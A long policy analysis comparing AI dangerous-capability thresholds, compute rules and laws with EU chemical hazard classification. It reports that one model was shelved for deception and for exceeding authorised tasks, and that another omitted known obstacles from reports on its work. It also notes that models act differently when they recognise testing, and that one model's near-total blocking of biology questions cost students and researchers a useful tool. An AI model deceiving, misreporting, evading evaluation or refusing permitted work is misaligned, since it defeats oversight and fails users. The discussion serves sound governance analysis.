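Transformer's article defends only the use of compute to spot new dangers and leaves open how to deal with them once they spread to smaller models. In hacking, measurements of open-weight models suggest that after a compute filter catches the first closed model with a new ability, regulators may have only four to seven months before anyone can download a model that matches it. The downloadable model might have taken too little compute for the filter to catch.

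## Whether dangerous-capability tests can play the role of hazard classification

A compute threshold can pick out a model for closer study, but somebody still has to find out how dangerous it is. Companies and authorities classify chemicals by comparing test results with criteria set in law. AI developers also compare test results with thresholds, but each developer sets its own.

### A biology test from start to finish

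SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the three weeks before its release on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the tests and results.

The threat is that a model gives expert help to somebody who wants to start an epidemic. Working with viruses takes practical skill as well as published instructions, and a lack of skill probably stops many people who might otherwise try. Testers cannot safely check whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus, so they use substitutes. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about research and laboratory work, with experts with PhD-level training as the baseline.

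SecureBio leaves refused questions out of a model's score. If a model refused 20 of 100 questions and answered 49 of the other 80 correctly, its score would be 61%. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give 49% and understate the model's knowledge.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for the experts. It did equally well on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. It scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio therefore saw no distinct jump in biological ability.

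OpenAI makes the official judgement itself, using both its own tests and outside ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at "High" for biological and chemical risk, the lower of its two capability thresholds. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards before release.

Those safeguards come in two layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it runs classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous conversations about biology. SecureBio received versions of the model with one or both layers removed. One of its tests measures whether a model can get round the screening that companies making DNA to order use to catch requests for dangerous sequences.

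| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Result on the screening test |
|---|---|
| Neither layer | Scored 69.8% |
| Classifiers off, first version | Refused 2.1% of requests |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Refused 100% of requests |
| Full safeguards | Refused 100% of requests |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request even with the classifiers off, so the 2.1% result was due to a fault in the first layer. SecureBio reported preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied the updated version a week later. The fault mattered because users may trick the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

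Of these results, the 69.8% comes closest to measuring hazard. Safeguards resemble the closed equipment around a toxic solvent, which reduces exposure but not hazard. A regulator needs both kinds of result, because a model that refuses everything today may become dangerous if somebody steals it or removes its safeguards.

### The companies' thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers. The frameworks describe which AI abilities would be dangerous and how the developer would respond. Capability thresholds are one of their common elements.

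The table shows the main thresholds of three leading developers. Anthropic's apply to chemical and biological weapons, while the other two companies use theirs for several kinds of danger.

| Company | Threshold | What the model could do | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon | At least its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers |
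| Anthropic | CB-2 | Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon | At least its "ASL-3" protections |
| OpenAI | High | Make existing routes to severe harm easier | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | Critical | Open up new routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes precautions | Precautions and a recommended level of security |

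OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the company's definitions, and its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the safeguards they trigger. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes that company's approach, summarizing the version of its framework published in April 2026.

The word "critical" can mean different things in different frameworks. The previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a critical level by identifying how a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. That seems closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Google DeepMind has since added "tracked capability levels" in some fields, according to an April 2026 update to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

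Anthropic also distinguishes between what it promises and what it recommends. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company will keep at least the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Anthropic thinks that at certain thresholds developers should provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it recommends this to the whole industry and does not commit to doing it alone.

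GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability provides an example at a higher threshold. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It paused internal work with the model unless the work met stricter security rules. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in later expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a browser's security sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system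 from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical, strengthened its safeguards and released it on 3 September.

This evidence is more direct than anything in the biology tests. A working attack on a real browser demonstrates the hazard, much as setting fire to a solvent shows that it is flammable. Evidence about biological weapons is more like evidence that a chemical causes cancer, where testers have to infer the danger from less direct results.

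Crossing the highest threshold also had a weaker consequence than a harmonised carcinogen classification, which normally leads to a ban on sales to the public. OpenAI released Astra first to a limited group of organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Its framework allows such a release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. This resembles authorisation under REACH, except that the company itself grants the permission.

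### Criteria and test methods

Under CLP, the EU's chemical classification law, every company uses the same criteria, some of which are numerical. For example, a substance is persistent if its half-life in fresh water is more than 40 days. The AI capability thresholds are set out in words, not numbers, so two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model provides "meaningful" help.

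The AI companies do not cover the same dangers in their frameworks. Google DeepMind has thresholds for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework. CLP also had gaps. It had no class for endocrine disruptors until 2023, but that gap was the same for every manufacturer.

Developers can also change their criteria quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The last revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and took effect the day Anthropic published it. By contrast, the hazard classes that the EU added in 2023 did not apply to all existing substances until November 2026. Quick changes make sense when models improve every few months, but they also let a company change a threshold that its next model is about to cross.

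Lawmakers have begun to require frameworks without standardising their contents. OpenAI (2026) has published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the code of practice under the EU AI Act. Developers are expected to explain their thresholds under both the law and the code, but neither specifies exactly how capable a model must be to cross one.

Test methods are somewhat closer to having a counterpart in AI. REACH generally requires companies to use test methods that the EU or ECHA recognises, many of them agreed internationally through the OECD, and to run toxicity studies under rules on good laboratory practice. A laboratory in Spain should therefore be able to repeat a Dutch study. In AI, SecureBio uses the Virology Capabilities Test on models from several developers, so outsiders can compare the results. SecureBio also follows the AEF-1 standard,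 which covers the independence and transparency of an assessment. AEF-1 is more like good laboratory practice than a common test method, because two evaluators could meet it while testing different abilities.

Many other tests are each owned by a single company. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which OpenAI asks a model to predict the results of biology experiments. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. This secrecy makes the test more trustworthy in one respect, but it also stops outsiders from repeating it. Chemical laboratories do not have this problem, because publishing the method of a rat study does not affect a solvent's result.

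### Who decides, and for whom

An AI developer's verdict on its own model resembles a chemical company's own classification of a substance, and AI has no counterpart to the EU's harmonised classifications. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Neither company's framework gives a public authority a role like that of ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment.

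Speed is the main advantage of leaving the decision to the developer. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after getting access, while ECHA's committee has 18 months to give an opinion. If a regulator took that long to decide, the model might be several generations out of date by then.

AI companies also treat missing evidence differently. Under CLP, a substance that nobody has tested for cancer normally carries no cancer warning. OpenAI began to tighten security around Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. A year earlier, OpenAI's system card *ChatGPT agent* had treated that product as High for biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Chemical regulators could learn from this, although a company can abandon a precaution it adopted voluntarily.

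A harmonised classification binds every company that sells the substance, while an AI developer's verdict on its own model binds no other company. For most models, this difference matters less than it would for chemicals. Melorane, the invented solvent, is the same molecule whichever company makes it, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 are different models, so each needs its own tests.

The gap is more serious for open-weight models, which many companies can run, modify and sell. If one company finds that such a model gives dangerous help with biology, the others do not have to add any safeguards. A shared classification would be most useful for these models, but it could not cover every modified copy, because fine-tuning can change what a model does. Regulators would need a rule for deciding when a modified model counts as a new one.

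### Checks on the developer's verdict

By finding the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio showed that outside testing can improve a model before release. SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities. SecureBio did not decide whether OpenAI could release the model.

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

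OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Comparing the AI evaluators to bank examiners is somewhat generous, because bank examiners work for a public authority that can order changes, whereas the evaluators are there by agreement with the company. But the evaluators can look for problems that the company did not report, which gives them an advantage over ECHA's staff, who mostly work from dossiers that companies submit. METR also works inside both companies, so it may notice if one applies a looser standard than the other, though confidentiality could prevent it from telling the public.

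Outside reviewers can check a company's verdict only from what it publishes. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's judgement that the model had not reached CB-2. It finds that the judgement depends mostly on tests run with people, and that the newest automated test for this threshold dates from May 2026. Tests with people can reveal practical help that an exam would miss, but they are slow and hard for outsiders to repeat.

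Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and kept the safeguards it was already using. It had reached the same conclusion about the previous model, Mythos 5, but called that "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Chemical law puts suspected carcinogens in a separate category, category 2, which still requires a warning. Capability thresholds mostly rank how severe the danger is and have no separate scale for the strength of the evidence. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. That would help with partly capable models, but a "suspected" category would better suit a model whose abilities are uncertain.

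### Errors in both directions

A test can underrate a model if the testers do not try hard enough to draw out its capabilities. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underrated its models was low, but allowing several attempts can still make a large difference. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise a working result.

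Refusals can hide an ability even more completely. On the DNA screening test, a tester with access only to the finished product would have seen GPT-6.2 Astra refuse every request, and might have learned nothing about its ability. With its safeguards removed, the model scored 69.8%. A regulator who wants to measure hazard therefore needs a version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply unless the model's weights are public.

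Tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so later models cannot score any higher even if they are much more dangerous. Models can still improve on the virology test, but once one scores nearly three times as high as the experts, the test can reveal little more about the lower threshold. Developers have to keep inventing harder tests for the upper threshold. Toxicologists do not have this problem, because the toxicity of a solvent does not increase from year to year.

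New tests also have problems. Bio-Probe uses only 21 experimental results, so a few lucky predictions could noticeably change the score. Turner also describes a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out simulated laboratory work, using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. This is closer to real laboratory work than an exam, but a simulation may leave out the contamination and failed steps that make such work difficult.

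Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a reassuring result may not hold in normal use.

Tests can also err in the other direction, when a high score does not lead to real harm. GPT-6.2 Astra far outperformed experts on virology questions, yet OpenAI did not place it at Critical for biology. This difference between score and classification is plausible because someone trying to make a weapon needs materials, equipment and manual skill as well as correct answers. Safeguards, if they work, can also keep most customers from using the ability. On the DNA screening test, the version without safeguards scored 69.8%, while ordinary users would have received no help.

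Overestimating a danger also does harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous tasks can look like ordinary research. Students and medical researchers therefore lost a useful tool. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic now offers the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong biology and hacking safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. REACH makes a similar distinction when it bans a carcinogen from shops but lets trained workers use it under controls.

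### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

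The reported failings concerned the model's alignment rather than dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier even though that model's hacking ability was at the Critical level. A capable model that also deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is harder to make safe, because it may cause harm even when nobody tries to misuse it.

OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product is good evidence that a company's tests can have commercial consequences. It is weaker evidence that the standards are strict enough. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the report. Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

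Hazard classification has no counterpart to an alignment test, because a chemical can't exceed its instructions or hide what it has done. A law that copied the chemical approach and classified models only by their capabilities would not have covered the reported reason for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra.

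## Combining compute thresholds with capability tests

Most laws on advanced AI start with training compute and add capability tests later. They differ in what a developer can do if a model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, and in whether anyone checks models below the compute threshold.

### The AI Act's presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

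The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The developer may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the extra duties apply.
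4. The Commission adds the model to a public list.

The developer bears the burden of proof, as does a chemical company that wants reduced testing under REACH Annex III. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could submit test results showing that it is far behind the leading models. Erben and colleagues suggest developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. Those test results would not exist yet at that point.

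The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The AI Act's Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists criteria that include the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its number of users. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the decision should rest on an overall assessment of such criteria. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only for new reasons.

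Designation is the closest thing in the AI Act to classifying a chemical as hazardous at any tonnage, but it covers only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a model must normally have been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude a model that can only play chess or predict the weather, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same reasoning, a model that only designs DNA would probably be excluded, although Annex XIII of the Act mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

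### From notification to testing

Once a model has systemic risk status, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a voluntary way to meet these duties.

A developer that signs the Code runs quick tests, which may be automated, at trigger points it chooses in advance. A trigger point can be an amount of training compute, a date, a stage of development or a decision to give more people access. Worrying results lead to deeper tests. Whatever the results, the developer must carry out a full assessment before release. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

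This is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommended. The main weakness is that the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

The experts who led drafting of this part of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. When they finished in 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, make the presumption quick to contest, or explore criteria based on capabilities.

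### What changed in 2026

The AI Act as amended in July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, although the Commission must update the figure when technology makes this necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

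LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission document lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating models. This is unfortunate if small models are becoming more dangerous, because designation is the only way to bring them under the stricter rules unless their developers volunteer them.

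Enforcement changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, access models and require developers to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

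Test methods remain unsettled. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet asked for technical standards for general-purpose models. Companies can follow the Code for now, but doing so does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that official standards would.

### Thresholds in the United States

*Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes most of the American thresholds in the table. The revenue figure for New York comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

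| Rule | General limit (FLOP) | Limit for biology models (FLOP) | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 | 10²⁶ | 10²³ | Not relevant |
| Treasury ban on certain investments, since 2025 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | Not relevant |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | None | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | None | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

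Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above the limit, share the results of safety tests and describe how they protected the model from theft. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Treasury rule is meant to limit American investment in Chinese AI companies. It bans certain deals above the limits in the table and requires investors to report others starting at 10²³ FLOP.

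California's law uses compute to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine how much their developers must do. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. REACH similarly uses tonnage partly to indicate what a company can afford, but revenue is a better, more direct measure of that. California must review its definition of a frontier model by January 2027.

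The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. It extended to any model distilled from one above both limits. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so the distillation clause is more useful here as an idea than as a guide to current law.

Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

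On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) also describes a June executive order that asks developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order calls this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on its testing framework, so developers can't easily tell whether a compute figure, a test result or something else would prompt the next intervention.

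### Testing again as compute rises

In their early safety frameworks, several companies used increases in compute to decide when to repeat dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold rise in "effective compute". OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, three months later, used a twofold rise. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise.

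Effective compute adjusts the raw compute figure for better methods. If a new method needs half the compute for the same result, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵. As compute grows from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a company would have to repeat its tests six times under the twofold rule, three times under the fourfold rule and twice under the sixfold rule.

A rule of this kind needs less updating than a fixed threshold because it compares each model with the last one tested. It also resembles REACH's tonnage bands, where each tenfold rise in tonnage requires new studies. But it depends on measuring effective compute, which Heim and Koessler consider much harder than counting operations.

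Developers can also improve a model without much extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore combined their compute rules with a requirement to run new tests after three months of such improvements. The EU's Code of Practice allows a similar combination but lets each developer set the intervals.

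### Testing small models that look dangerous

REACH Annex III uses inexpensive predictions to decide which low-tonnage substances need fuller data. AI regulators could similarly require full tests of a small model with warning signs, such as training data rich in virology, training on a leading model's outputs, or a high score on a short automated test.

A short, cheap test can replace most of the expensive full tests. Suppose 20 of 2,000 small models are dangerous, and the short test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Developers would then run full tests on 117 models instead of 2,000, and would find 18 of the 20 dangerous ones.

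Capability tests can only detect dangers that their designers have thought of, so a model with a new kind of dangerous skill might pass easily. A warning sign also has to trigger the right tests, which Annex III of REACH does not ensure. In AI, a warning sign of hacking ability should lead to a full test of that ability.

The AI Act's designation procedure comes closest to this design, because Annex XIII lets the Commission consider a model's training data and benchmark results. But the Act does not require small developers to run a screening test, so the Commission would first have to notice the model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise compute thresholds but still want some bright line, because a qualitative test with several parts, like the one in Annex XIII, would leave companies unsure whether the law covers them. A published exam with a pass mark would be clearer than Annex XIII, but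 developers could train their models to do badly on it.

### Lower limits for more dangerous fields

The Seveso III directive on industrial accidents sets lower quantity limits for more dangerous chemicals. Executive Order 14110 applied the same idea by setting the compute limit for biology models at a thousandth of the general one, as did McKernon and colleagues in their proposal for a register of models. In the Treasury rule, the biology limit is a tenth of the general one.

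Specialised biology models can be dangerous at a size where chatbots are not. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A lower compute threshold for certain fields would partly address that objection, and developers would know before training whether it applied, because they know what data they will use. SB 53 has no such threshold and covers only models designed for general use.

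The strongest objection is that lawmakers have little evidence for any particular number, as the hundredfold difference between the two American gaps suggests. Seveso III bases its limits on a chemical's test results, whereas a compute limit for biology models treats the subject of the training data as a sign of danger. Most biology models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP may be harmless research tools.

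There is also a way round a limit that applies only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could mix in enough ordinary text to bring the biological share below half. Seveso III deals with a similar problem by adding up fractions of each limit, and a compute rule could do the same:

general compute ÷ 10²⁶ + biological compute ÷ 10²³ ≥ 1

The rule would cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on data that is 10% DNA and 90% text, because the biological part contributes 1.5 and the general part about 0.01. This formula is adapted from Seveso III, and none of the AI rules above contains it. It would work only for fields that a regulator can recognise in the data. That is easier for DNA than for hacking, since a model can learn both programming and attack from ordinary computer code.

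### Controls for proven danger at any size

A company that sells a known carcinogen faces controls under EU chemical law even if it sells only 500 kilograms a year. The equivalent rule for AI would require safeguards for any model that tests show to be seriously dangerous, whatever its training compute. Such a rule would matter most for abilities that spread quickly to models anyone can download, as hacking has.

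Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) that if discovering a danger brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. Chemical law creates the same incentive below one tonne a year, but at higher tonnages REACH requires tests whether or not a company suspects a hazard. An AI law would likewise need a separate duty to test, perhaps based on compute for large models and on warning signs for small ones.

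The AI Act already allows for this in part, since a model can qualify through its measured capabilities without reaching 10²⁵ FLOP. But it judges those capabilities relative to the leading models. Suppose the best model of 2026 can help a novice attack a power grid, and a small model can do the same in 2028. By then the leading models may be far more capable, so the small one might no longer count as having "high impact capabilities", even though it is just as dangerous to the grid. Under EU chemical law, a carcinogen keeps its classification even if a stronger one is discovered. For this design to work, the AI Act would have to describe the danger in absolute terms, as companies' capability thresholds mostly do.

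### Duties that grow with use

If the number of users is AI's closest equivalent to tonnage, a law could require more monitoring and faster incident reports as a model's user base grows.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, though defending a different proposal, give a good argument for not relying on capability tests alone. Hundreds of millions of people, along with banks and government agencies, might rely on one AI system. An attacker who found a way to manipulate it could disrupt all of them at once, even if the model had no weapons-related capabilities. A capability test for biology or hacking would not detect this risk.

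User numbers are a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, however. A solvent generally does more harm as more people breathe it in, but one capable terrorist may be enough to cause a disaster with a dangerous model. A model with 200 users could therefore need stricter safeguards than one with 200 million. Wide use should add to the duties that dangerous capabilities trigger, and a small user base should not exempt a developer from those duties.

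The AI Act includes a version of this design. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also consider the number of individual users. Both this approach and Heim and Koessler's suggestion of combining user numbers with compute are hard to apply to downloadable models.

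### Three models under three rules

A comparison of three invented models shows where each kind of rule fails.

- The large model has 250 billion parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, which took 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It writes well but is weak at hacking and biology.
- The biology model took 10²⁴ FLOP and trained almost entirely on DNA. It cannot hold a conversation, but it can design dangerous viral sequences.
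- The small model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, a trillion of them from a private run of a leading model with 500 billion parameters. Its total, including the compute for producing those tokens, is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is very good at hacking.

The first rule requires strict safeguards for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The second requires tests for models above that threshold, and the results determine the safeguards. The third requires tests for every model.

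| Model | Compute alone | Compute, then tests | Tests at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | Unnecessary safeguards | Tests, then release without strict safeguards | Tests, then release without strict safeguards |
| Biology model | No action | No action | Safeguards, if the tests cover biological design |
| Small model | No action | No action | Safeguards |

A compute threshold alone misclassifies all three models. Adding tests above the threshold helps the large model's developer but leaves the two dangerous models untested. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger some precautions, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Those precautions would protect the public during the large model's tests.

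Testing every model works best here, but written questions would miss the biology model's abilities because it can't answer them. Testers would have to use it to generate sequences and have experts or other software judge them.

The compute-first rule can reach the same results with two additions. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biology would cover the biology model, and a short hacking test would probably cover the small model. These additions look more effective here than they would be in general, because lawmakers already know about both dangers. If another small model had a dangerous skill that nobody had predicted, only a broad set of tests for models of every size would have a chance of finding it.

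None of the following rules would automatically have covered both dangerous models. The AI Act presumes that the large model has systemic risk, and the Commission could designate the small one but probably not the biology model. All three are below California's limit. Executive Order 14110 would have covered only the biology model. New York's 2025 bill would have covered the small model if its teacher exceeded both of the bill's limits.

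### The cost of testing everything

Testing every leading model is affordable because there are few of them. If a full set of dangerous-capability tests cost a hypothetical $500,000 per model, testing 30 leading models would cost $15 million, while testing 2,000 smaller ones would cost $1 billion.

The burden on each developer differs even more. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP. At that rate, training the large model costs about $32 million and training the small one costs about $1.2 million. The tests would add under 2% to the cost of the large model and about 40% to the cost of the small one. Because of the same difficulty, EU chemical law requires only light testing at low tonnages.

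Basic screening of small AI models could cost far less than the equivalent for chemicals, because regulators can automate many of the cheaper tests and don't need animals. The full tests, especially those that involve people, would remain expensive.

### Modified models and released weights

A chemical's properties do not change after testing, but anyone with a model's parameters can retrain it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the large model, that is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Freshfields explains that a company that does not know the original figure can use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

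These limits are far above the compute that modification usually takes. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute of the main training run, which for the large model would be 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the limit. Pinsent Masons reported that when the Commission was drafting the rule, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to make anyone a provider of a model with systemic risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that California's vetoed SB 1047 set its limit at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

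Such rules spare thousands of small companies from paperwork, but compute seems a particularly bad guide to how dangerous a modification is. A small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous specialty. Another study in the same series as Erben and colleagues' proposes judging modified models by how much their behaviour has changed. This would be closer to hazard classification, and a company could measure the change by running a short standard test before and after the modification.

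The timing of tests matters more when a company releases a model's parameters for download. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot withdraw parameters that people have already downloaded. REACH lets companies sell high-tonnage substances while the most informative tests are still pending. A similar arrangement might be tolerable for a hosted model with good monitoring, but it would be reckless for a downloadable model because bad results would arrive too late for the company to withdraw it.

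AI regulators also have no equivalent of the no-effect level in a chemical safety report. Nobody has established how much help with hacking or biology a model can safely give, so regulators cannot combine a model's test score and its number of users into one measure of risk. Until they can, AI rules will have to treat capability and scale of use as separate reasons for action.

### Regulating developers instead of models

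Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating companies. In their sample text, the law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They offer the figure as an illustration and do not settle what the duties should be.

One argument for basing thresholds on a company's annual spending is that training compute is becoming hard to define. A law has to say, for example, whether a failed training run counts and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If an AI system covered by the law discovers a more efficient design, the law must also say whether it covers smaller models built with that design. Companies can exploit unclear answers to stay below a compute limit. Annual spending changes more slowly than a company's models do, and officials without technical training can follow it more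 easily.

The approach would also catch some dangers that no test of a single model can reveal. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or run dozens of small models that are more dangerous together than any one is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare leading AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the company's internal controls fail. They contrast banks' products with a medicine, which normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. By that reasoning, REACH's focus on individual substances suits chemicals better than AI.

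Seveso III is a partial precedent in chemical law because it makes the operator responsible for the safety of a whole site. A rule for AI developers would extend that idea to everything a company trains and runs.

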